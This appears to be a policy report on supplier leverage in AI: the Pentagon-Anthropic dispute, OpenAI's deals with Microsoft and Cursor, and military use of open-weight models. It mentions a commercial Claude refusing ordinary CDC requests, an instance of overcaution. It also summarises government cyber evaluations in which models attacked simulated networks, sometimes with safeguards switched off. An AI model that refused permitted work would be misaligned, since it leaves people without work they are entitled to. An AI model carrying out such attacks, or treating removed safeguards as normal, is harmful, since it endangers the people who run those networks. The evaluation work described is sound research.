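We know more about where the armed forces used Claude than about how much it helped them. The D.C. Circuit accepted in April that the department had used it since 2024 "in connection with various military operations" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)). Freedom Bunker relays a CNBC report that Claude supported American operations in the Iran war, even after the talks collapsed. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used it in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The facts in the California order don't confirm either report or describe what Claude did.

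One dispute concerned an operation that the order does not name. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in it when speaking to one of the department's software suppliers. He did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Amodei told the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

The department's own behaviour is better evidence that it valued the model. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Amodei in person, and he insisted that Anthropic keep providing service for months even though he was about to call the company a security risk. But he could have wanted that time only to avoid disruption. Neither his praise nor the long phase-out shows whether Claude made intelligence analysis faster or an operation more likely to succeed.

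The government also remained interested in Anthropic's later models. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began deploying it, according to news reports cited in the California order. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it was good at finding and fixing weaknesses in software. When CNBC asked him in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude, he ruled out "war activities" and supply chain work, which leaves room for other uses.

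### Five ways to influence a military decision

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, use the Anthropic dispute to ask how a company can influence an armed force that it does not command. They define decision sovereignty as a state's control over six things:

- which AI outputs may inform which actions
- which model gets which task
- which version of a model is in use
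- what a model refuses to do
- the records of what happened
- the final approval of any action

An officer can approve every strike and still lack this control if a supplier determines which options the officer sees. Wei and Shu identify five ways suppliers can gain such influence. They report no experiments and promote their own system, whose workings they keep secret, so the two conflicts are a useful check on their claims.

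They call the first "policy injection", which means that a supplier builds use restrictions into its terms of service or the model itself. Both companies' terms prohibited certain uses, but the terms did little on their own. Microsoft's terms did not stop the unit from storing the calls. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its two limits on Claude Gov and relied on the department to honor its contract.

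Restrictions trained into a model can have more effect. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Those refusals inconvenienced an office, but a similar refusal during a military operation could get people killed. This is partly why the two courts described Claude differently. Lin stressed that the contractual limits could not enforce themselves, while Katsas stressed what training can prevent a model from doing.

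Another danger is "version drift", in which an update changes what a model recommends or refuses. Neither conflict provides an example. Claude Gov does not change after delivery, and Anthropic has to train an entirely new model to replace it. The department and its cloud providers test the replacement before anyone uses it, so the department can reject an update. However, if it kept an old model indefinitely, it would miss the improvements in newer ones and fall behind.

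The threat to withdraw service works best for a cloud company. Microsoft did withdraw service, although the Guardian's first report had given its customer 50 days' warning. Anthropic could withhold future models, but it could not shut down a copy of Claude on the department's systems, just as a developer cannot recall published weights. In their dispute, the department, not Anthropic, threatened to withdraw, and Anthropic offered a smooth handover.

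Wei and Shu also worry that an operator may be unable to find out why a model refused a request or left something out. The department was similarly concerned about hidden biases in Claude. It conceded that Claude was no worse in this respect than other models, so buying from OpenAI would not remove the problem.

The suppliers could not see much of their customers' work either, a point Wei and Shu leave out. Smith's evidence concerned how much storage and AI the ministry used, and Microsoft began its review because of a newspaper article. Anthropic could not read the department's prompts. This severely limits what use restrictions can achieve, because a supplier can't object to a use it never learns about.

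The last of the five is also the slowest, as Wei and Shu suggest that officials who work with one model for years may come to treat its limits as normal. The department worked under Anthropic's two limits for about two years without calling the limits a security risk. But it then rejected them outright and changed the wording of all its AI contracts, so any such acceptance was shallow.

As a remedy, Wei and Shu propose that armed forces treat models as interchangeable parts of a system that the state owns. The state's software would choose a model for each task, put the answers in a common format, and require human approval before any consequential action. As a test, they suggest asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew.

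Unit 8200 seems to have passed that test, if the Guardian's account of the transfer is right. The department gave itself up to 180 days to replace Claude, and some of its contractors had to redesign products they had built with it. To be able to replace a model, a customer has to keep testing a second one and may have to give up features that only the first provides. Switching also doesn't help with a task that every available supplier has trained its models to refuse.

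### Who could afford to walk away

Storage is fairly easy to replace. If another cloud was nearly as good as Azure and the move took days, Microsoft could have demanded very little from the unit in return for continued service. It could refuse to take part in the surveillance but had no good way to make the unit stop.

Claude was harder to replace, as the six-month phase-out suggests. But the department had other suppliers that would accept its terms. It also had a reason to switch, despite the difficulty, that the Israeli unit did not have. If it had let Anthropic keep its limits, other suppliers might have asked for limits too. Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of the company. Making an example of one supplier is more useful to a customer that buys from many and expects to negotiate with all of them again.

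Microsoft gave up part of one customer's business and calmed some of its critics, so its loss was probably small. Anthropic stood to lose far more than a $200 million agreement. It told the court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

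The company survived this comfortably, though few other AI developers could have taken the same risk. Adevărul reports that the company's stock-market listing in November raised $81.3 billion, and the D.C. Circuit noted that its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the ban. The measures might have done more damage if Lin had not suspended the broadest of them on 26 March, less than a month after they began.

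A customer that also regulates its supplier can threaten business that has nothing to do with its own purchases. Suppose a contract is worth 1 to a supplier. An ordinary customer can threaten only to end the contract, so the supplier will accept demands that cost it up to 1. A government can also threaten a ban that would cost the supplier another 20. If the supplier sees a 25 per cent chance that the courts will let the ban stand, it expects to lose

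1 + 0.25 × 20 = 6

by refusing, and will accept demands that cost it up to 6. If the chance is only 5 per cent, the figure falls to 2. The numbers are invented, but they show why the lawsuits affect future negotiations as well as this one. On this reasoning, Anthropic either valued its two limits very highly or expected to win in court.

Israel had no comparable power over Microsoft's business in the rest of the world. The US government used its power over Anthropic twice in four months, first as a customer refusing to buy and then, in June, as a licensing authority. Its own interests still constrained it. Several agencies wanted Mythos, and in April White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on it while government lawyers defended the ban in court.

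If the September ruling stands, a developer that trains limits into its models risks exclusion from American defence work, even if it acts in good faith and cannot interfere with the models after delivery. A smaller company that earns most of its revenue from the Pentagon would find it much harder than Anthropic did to refuse "all lawful uses".

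## OpenAI as Microsoft's customer and Cursor's supplier

OpenAI buys from a more powerful company and sells to smaller ones. For years it could get computing power only from Microsoft, and it spent much of 2025 and 2026 negotiating its way out of that arrangement. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, an AI coding tool, because Elon Musk's SpaceX had bought Cursor, but OpenAI reversed that decision about three months later.

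### From one cloud to any cloud

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and later became its exclusive cloud provider. The companies revised their contract at least three times between January 2025 and April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

The January 2025 revision let OpenAI get new computing capacity elsewhere, but only if Microsoft first declined to provide it. Microsoft gave up this right of first refusal in October 2025, in an agreement under which OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

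Microsoft still had the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models on its cloud. The two companies ended this on 27 April 2026, and Microsoft (2026) lists the new terms:

- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, though they will normally appear on Azure first.
- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI goes on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.
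- Microsoft stops paying a share of revenue to OpenAI.

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for keeping everything it earns from reselling OpenAI's products.

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, up to a total of $38 billion, according to AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal*. It would reach that cap after $190 billion of revenue. The payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI achieves artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most work at least as well as people. Nobody agrees on how to measure AGI, so the old terms left room for a dispute over when the payments should end.

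Microsoft also owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to Particle News, a stake worth roughly $228 billion at OpenAI's valuation of February 2026. This gives Microsoft less reason to charge OpenAI more or cut off its computing power. If Microsoft charged an extra $1 billion and OpenAI's value fell by the same amount, the stake would lose about $270 million, so Microsoft would still gain overall. But if cutting off OpenAI's computing power halved the company's value, Microsoft's stake would lose about $114 billion.

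### What other suppliers were worth to OpenAI

OpenAI soon turned to other suppliers of computing power. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years. In November OpenAI agreed to buy another $38 billion worth from Amazon over seven years. Together these two contracts were larger than the new commitment to Azure.

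Suppose Microsoft charges OpenAI 100 a year for computing power, and Oracle offers the same amount for 90. OpenAI can't use Oracle's offer while it can buy only from Microsoft. If it can buy anywhere, it saves 10 by leaving, so Microsoft has to lower its price or risk losing the business. But if OpenAI has already promised to pay Microsoft 60 whether or not it uses the service, it can move only the remaining 40 and saves 4. A long purchase commitment therefore reduces the bargaining power OpenAI gains from having a second supplier. The size of that reduction depends on what happens if OpenAI needs less than it promised to buy, and the companies haven't published those terms.

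Cloud companies have good reason to ask for such commitments. Oracle has to build data centres before it can rent them out, and a customer free to leave could demand a lower price once they were finished.

However, a commitment only helps a supplier if the customer can pay. The Oracle contract averages about $60 billion a year, several times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. If OpenAI's revenue fell short, Oracle might have to accept worse terms, since few other companies could rent that much capacity. This risk is smaller while computing power remains scarce.

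Microsoft has been reducing its dependence on other companies' models. Yicai's *OpenAI与SpaceX合作 旗下模型将登陆Grok Build* (2026) links to a November report that Microsoft was introducing its own models to compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

### The hold-up problem

Once a company has built its product around one supplier, that supplier may charge it more. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave a classic account of it in 1978. The UAE faces it with the data centres it has already built for American chips. Hold-up can also do harm before anyone raises a price, because a customer that sees the danger may not invest at all.

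Take a coding company that earns 5 from a simple product that works with any model. For 4, it could adapt the product closely to one supplier's model and earn 12, which would leave it with 8. Once it has spent the 4, however, it would go back to earning 5 if it lost that supplier, so the supplier can demand up to 12 − 5 = 7 for staying. If the two split this equally, the supplier takes 3.5 and the company keeps

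12 − 4 − 3.5 = 4.5.

That is less than the 5 it started with. A company that expects this will stay with the simple product, and the supplier gets nothing extra either.

Supporting a second model could make the investment worthwhile again. Suppose this costs another 1 and lets the company earn 9 if the first supplier withdraws. The first supplier can then demand at most 3. If the company and the supplier split that equally, the company keeps 12 − 4 − 1 − 1.5 = 5.5, which is more than it would earn from the simple product, even if it never uses the second model.

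A contract that fixed the price in advance would be cheaper than a second model, but no contract can cover everything. A coding company also wants next year's models, which don't exist yet. Klein, Crawford and Alchian suggested that when contracts fail, the two companies may do better to merge. Cursor tried both diversifying its models and merging.

### How Cursor ended up with SpaceX

Cursor became popular partly because programmers could choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. By April 2026 it had annualised revenue of $2 billion, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. He also points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had their own computing power, models and customers, while Cursor had mainly customers.

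Cursor's suppliers were also its competitors. The Decoder (2026) reports that OpenAI sells a coding tool called Codex, and that Anthropic sells Claude Code, which was taking more and more of Cursor's customers. Cursor responded with its own model, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could take away. It turned out to be a modified version of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI.

In April Cursor partnered with SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI two months earlier and had far more computing power than Cursor. SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it a $10 billion break-up fee, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. It completed the purchase on 14 August. By then Cursor was offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI unit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after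 SpaceX acquisition*).

The merger gave Cursor a model developer that no longer competed with it. But it also meant that by supplying Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic were now supplying Musk.

### From notice to new agreement

On 28 August, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's contract and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company "cannot be confident that SpaceX will use our technology within our terms of service". It says that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It also links to a news report that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. A coding tool sends a model many difficult tasks and gets detailed answers back, so Cursor's owner would be well placed to distil OpenAI's models again.

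The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, and kept its existing models available for that period. It refused to add new ones, including Astra, its next and most advanced model.

Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, said OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic. He said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" and was talking to OpenAI about a solution (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models*, 2026). Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". Anthropic, whose Claude models already handled a large share of Cursor's use, promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

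Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by opening their own OpenAI accounts and paying OpenAI directly. However, *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (Tom's Guide, 2026) lists features that would not have worked this way, such as autocomplete and agents that run in the cloud.

On 12 November, OpenAI extended the access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 30 November, SpaceX changed Cursor's name to Grok Build. Two days later, the companies announced an agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool and adds the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs, but it has not explained what those protections are. Neither company has disclosed the price (Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*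 (2026)).

The existing models were therefore available throughout. Cursor's users seem to have gone without Astra from its release in September until December, unless they paid OpenAI directly. That was a modest loss, but it would have grown with every new release.

### How strong was OpenAI's position?

If Truell's 5 per cent is right, OpenAI could not have done Cursor much immediate harm. If Cursor's revenue was proportional to its traffic, about $100 million of its $2 billion depended on OpenAI's models, and some users of those models would have switched to Claude or Grok. Truell had an obvious interest in giving a low figure, and no independent count has confirmed it. A share of traffic can also understate a model's importance if programmers save the model for their hardest problems, or if companies will not buy Cursor without it.

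OpenAI didn't stand to lose much revenue either, and it could have gained customers for Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal made access to models a competitive weapon. Rivalry with Cursor, a years-long feud with Musk and fear of distillation are all consistent with the August decision, and more than one may have contributed to it.

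The deadline in the contract may matter more than any of them. If OpenAI had let it pass, it would have lost its right to cancel over the change of ownership, and with it much of its leverage over how SpaceX used OpenAI's models. Giving notice kept that leverage and risked little, because OpenAI could extend the access later, as it did. Its offer of Astra then gave SpaceX a reason to accept stricter terms. This is an inference from the sequence of events. OpenAI called the decision "incredibly tough" and has never described it as a bargaining move.

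OpenAI has not explained why it changed course. Clubic relays unconfirmed guesses by TechCrunch. OpenAI was trying to increase its revenue before a stock-market listing and might not have wanted to abandon a popular coding tool. SpaceX might have wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product that had just cost it $60 billion, and might also have hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI.

SpaceX has become a large supplier of computing power, which makes that last guess more plausible. Anthropic reportedly pays it $1.25 billion a month. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that SpaceX also held talks about leasing capacity to Microsoft. Anthropic both sells models to SpaceX and rents computing power from it, so it had more to lose from a quarrel than OpenAI did. This may help explain why Anthropic promised to support Cursor.

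Anthropic had been much less accommodating a year earlier. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, another coding tool, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf said it had less than a week's notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for the company to be selling Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through in July. Cognition, a different AI company, bought what remained of Windsurf, and Anthropic restored access.

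In both cases the supplier acted because of who the buyer was, before the new owner had misused the tool. A supplier's ability to do this also affects what a coding company is worth, because any buyer that competes with a major model developer has to allow for losing that developer's models. Cursor had 76 days to prepare, while Windsurf had to look for other sources of Claude within days.

### What competition authorities have found

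In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. The staff found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. They warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and for other companies to get computing power and skilled engineers. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

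Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but did not control it, and noted that OpenAI had come to rely less on Microsoft for computing power. The revisions that improved OpenAI's bargaining position therefore also helped Microsoft with its regulators. In a separate inquiry into cloud services, the authority found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switch providers each year.

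The low rate of switching could reflect lock-in, but it could also reflect satisfied customers. The right to buy from anyone may also be worth less than it appears because, as the OECD found, demand for computing power often exceeds supply. A customer can't threaten to move to a cloud that has no spare capacity. OpenAI got around this by ordering capacity years in advance, which a small developer can't afford to do.

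Competition rules offer a customer in Cursor's position much less help. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets cloud customers leave at two months' notice and, from January 2027, bans switching charges. It makes leaving easier but doesn't require suppliers to keep serving their customers. American and European courts rarely order a company to supply a competitor, and usually do so only if the company is dominant and its product is very hard to replace. A coding tool that relies on other models for 95 per cent of its traffic would struggle to show that. Cursor's right to 76 days' notice came from its contract, and a smaller customer on OpenAI's standard terms might not have had that right.

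## Open-weight models in the hands of armed forces

Cursor built its own coding model on the published weights of Kimi K2.5, which no supplier could take back. Armed forces can also build on published weights, with or without the developer's permission. The first well-known case was ChatBIT, a military chatbot that Chinese researchers built on weights published by the American company Meta.

### ChatBIT and Llama

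In a June 2024 paper, six researchers from three Chinese institutions described ChatBIT. They intended it to process intelligence and give reliable information for operational decisions (The Japan Times, 2024). Two of the institutions belong to the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), Reuters reported (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). According to The Decoder, the researchers built ChatBIT by further training Llama 2 13B, a fairly small model with 13 billion parameters, on 100,000 records of military conversations.

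The paper claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were nearly 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, according to EM360Tech (2024). Some headlines applied the 90 per cent figure to ChatBIT itself. Reuters noted that the researchers had not explained how they measured performance or said whether anyone was using the tool.

Llama 2 was almost a year old by then, and Meta had released its successor. Training on 100,000 conversations can teach a model military vocabulary and the form of a good answer, but it adds little general ability. ChatBIT is therefore better evidence that the PLA's researchers could get American weights than that the weights made the PLA stronger.

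Meta's licence prohibited military use (SiliconANGLE, 2024), and Meta called the PLA's use unauthorised. It could do little else, because it had no account to close and could not realistically enforce the licence against a Chinese military academy.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and it later extended the offer to several allies. Scale AI began offering a version called Defense Llama for military planning and intelligence work. Meta's decision made no practical difference to the PLA, but it mattered to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which would have respected the licence. Until then, Meta's ban had mainly restrained the American armed forces.

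RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) finds that global forums on AI governance have paid little attention to military use of open models.

### From Llama to DeepSeek and Qwen

The PLA no longer needs American weights. By July 2026 Chinese developers supplied practically all the up-to-date open language models in the world, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*

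The public evidence of Chinese military interest in these models consists mostly of procurement notices. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A few months earlier, a senior American official had told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records. The official's count included companies and institutes linked to the Chinese defence industry, and Reuters could not verify it. A tender shows that a military buyer wanted a system, but not that anyone delivered it or that it worked.

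Other evidence comes from experiments. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours. Their claim covers the speed of the assessments, not their quality. Beihang University filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out support tasks on its own. This brings the model closer to use in a military product, though not necessarily closer to use in combat.

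None of these records shows a Chinese unit using DeepSeek or Qwen in an operation, though an armed force would be unlikely to announce it. The best-documented AI operation by a group linked to the Chinese state is still the espionage campaign of September 2025, in which the hackers used Claude. They could have downloaded DeepSeek's weights for free, but they chose a hosted model whose use Anthropic could monitor and cut off. They presumably thought Claude's better performance was worth the risk of discovery.

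### What Kimi K3 could do for a hacker

Outsiders can measure what a published model gives its users better in cyber operations than in any other military field. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot AI published its weights.

One test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent weaknesses in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The model is told about a weakness and has to turn it into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models, scored 24 per cent, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved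 it on none.

The other test was the simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, on which Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models succeeded in six and seven.

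Ten attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate. A model with a true success rate of one in three would still succeed at most once in ten attempts about 10 per cent of the time. The attacker also started with access to the network, which had no active defenders, set off no alarms and contained a route deliberately left for the attacker. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. The testers had also switched off the safeguards on the American models used for comparison.

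A low success rate matters less to an attacker with many targets. If each attempt independently had a one in ten chance of succeeding, ten attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. In a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

The best closed models have since taken control of a much better protected simulated network. In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). This network had no human defenders either, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

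### How many months behind?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time, by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this for hacking, as does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a combined index from Epoch AI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and Epoch AI each use an index of general ability. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, compares the length of the tasks that models can complete (its report is summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

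| Estimate | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, combined hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, length of task | Leading models | About 4.4 months |
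| Raschka, general ability on 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, same index and date | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 177 days |

The gap therefore seems to be about three or four months in general ability and four to seven in hacking. AISI measured a hacking gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models have probably caught up somewhat. Barry's higher figure for the newer GLM-5.3 gives some reason to doubt that the gap is still closing, though Barry and AISI use different tests.

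Moonshot may have widened the gap in hacking ability. It says it removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want to publish weights that extended the frontier of cyber capability. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express, the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the restrictions. Nobody outside the company has verified this, and the restricted model still beat Kimi K3.

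For an armed force, the gap on a given day matters more than the gap at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open-weight model had replaced it. Developers may also have stronger unreleased models, which would give a government that can use them a longer lead than these figures.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the four-to-seven-month gap in hacking held, an open model would match Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns against this kind of prediction because it took its measurements before any open-model developer had tried to match the large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026.

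### What the developer and its government gain

A developer that publishes its best model gives away something it could have sold, but it can gain many users. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on the routing service OpenRouter were open-weight, and Chinese developers had made seven of them. But according to an earlier count by the Linux Foundation, developers of closed models took 96 per cent of the spending on models there between May and September 2025.

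American companies also use Chinese models this way. Huang and Li's *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love* reports that the delivery company DoorDash sends its hardest tasks to Anthropic's Fable and simpler ones to Kimi K2.6. On the platform of Vercel, an American startup, DeepSeek's share of AI use rose from 1 per cent to 23 per cent between April and June 2026, while its share of spending stayed in the low single digits.

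Huang and Li report that Beijing long regarded the spread of Chinese models as soft power. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that openness also helped Chinese developers who were behind the Americans win trust and recognition abroad. If foreign programmers build their tools around Chinese models, China may gain more influence over technical standards, though evidence of that is harder to find than evidence that they use the models.

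Turning this popularity into bargaining power is much harder. China can't take back a published model or publish one for friendly countries only. It can only threaten to withhold the next version, which would deprive every foreign user at once. If it did so, on Raschka's figures, a user who moved from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Amazon Ergo would fall back 84 days. That loss is real but small compared with losing chips, and the user could put it off for a while by keeping the old Chinese model.

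A supplier also decides what to leave out of future versions, as Moonshot did with hacking. A foreign cyber unit that had built its tools around Kimi K3 would probably still want K3.1 Pro because it is the better model, but the improvement would be smaller than Moonshot could have provided.

### Beijing's second thoughts

In July 2026 China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and the developer Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Officials worried that adversaries could turn openly shared technology against China. Ten days later Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source. The same speech also demanded security and control, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, though many people took Xi's call as settling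 the matter.

On 16 October the ministry proposed export licences for the weights and other core technology of large models. According to ChinaTalk, a model would need a licence if it met any of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures, such as performance or use.

No Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold, but Kimi K3 is well above the second. The third is so vague that it could cover many more models. The draft would also ban exports of AI agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A foreign armed force could still download a general model but would have to build the military tool itself, as the makers of ChatBIT did.

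The draft makes generous exceptions. It does not cover technology that is already public, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that open-source exports could get licences automatically. Foreigners could also keep using hosted Chinese models without a licence. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, cut off hosted access. Washington then removed its own control on weights a month after Beijing proposed one. Beijing's approach would preserve more leverage, because a developer that hosts a model can still end the service.

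Companies had to register exports of the listed technologies from the day the draft appeared. Within a week, a social media account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models for use abroad (The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026)). Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the post named no models, destinations or documents.

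Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro on 4 November is better evidence that open releases could continue. Anyone could download the model, which the company describes as being in the 3-trillion-parameter class, above the proposed threshold. But the public consultation ran until 15 November, and ChinaTalk had pointed out that developers had a reason to publish large models before the rules became final. The release therefore doesn't show how Beijing will treat the next one.

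Many states keep Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American controls. Woodward and Rogoyski consider these models both more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. China's draft export controls don't threaten models that a state has already downloaded, but those models fall further behind over time. If Kimi K3.1 Pro were the last strong open model, its users would be 15 months behind by December 2027. Indian companies can't be sure of future releases from DeepSeek or Alibaba, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

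American open models such as Ergo would reduce the loss if Beijing stopped releases of Chinese models. They offer less protection against restrictions by Washington, since a government that restricted hosted models might restrict new weights too.

Beijing could also favor friendly armed forces over their rivals by stopping open releases and letting Moonshot license weights to chosen governments. A rival without a license would have to guess how good the model was. When weights are published, a rival can download the same model and test it, although it can't see how the recipient has adapted it.

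### Do open weights help the weak or the strong?

Weaker states have the most to gain from open-weight models because they can rarely get an equivalent any other way. A state with few skilled hackers can download a model that will attempt a cyberattack that would take a human expert 20 hours, and can remove any safeguards. It can run the model on an isolated network, where no supplier can see its plans, change the model or end the service. Unlike the Pentagon, which could not get Anthropic to remove two restrictions, it doesn't need a supplier to lift restrictions on how it uses the model.

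Such an attempt can be cheap. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, its longest runs on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

When a model's weights are published, the stronger side may gain little because it already has better closed models. Suppose A has 2 units of military strength and B has 6, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total. A's chance is 2/8, or 0.25. If the published model adds 2 units to A's strength and none to B's, A's chance rises to 4/10, or 0.4.

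But a free download is of little use to a state that lacks the chips to run it. Mozilla's report lists 64 or more accelerators for running Kimi K3 and says that most who hold the open model cannot run it. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading open model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The leading open model was about 3 points behind the leading closed one. A poor state can therefore lose far more performance from a shortage of hardware than from having no closed model.

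Staff and data are also scarce. Researchers at one of the world's largest armed forces built ChatBIT, and they had access to military records that a smaller state might have few of. A rich state can adapt the model for many tasks and run thousands of copies. If neither side in the example had a comparable model before, publication might add 0.5 to A's strength and 6 to B's. A's chance would then fall to 2.5/14.5, or 0.17, even though both sides downloaded the same model.

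Stronger states also benefit from getting new capabilities first. AISI regards the months before open models catch up as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix their weaknesses. A state without access to those models doesn't get that head start, but it faces the same attackers once equivalent weights are public. In June 2026, American network defenders regained access to Mythos 5 before foreign ones did.

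Which effect is larger probably depends on the task. An attack on a poorly defended network may need only a few copies of a model, so open weights could help a weak state a good deal. Work that needs many copies, such as searching intercepted messages, favours whoever has more chips.

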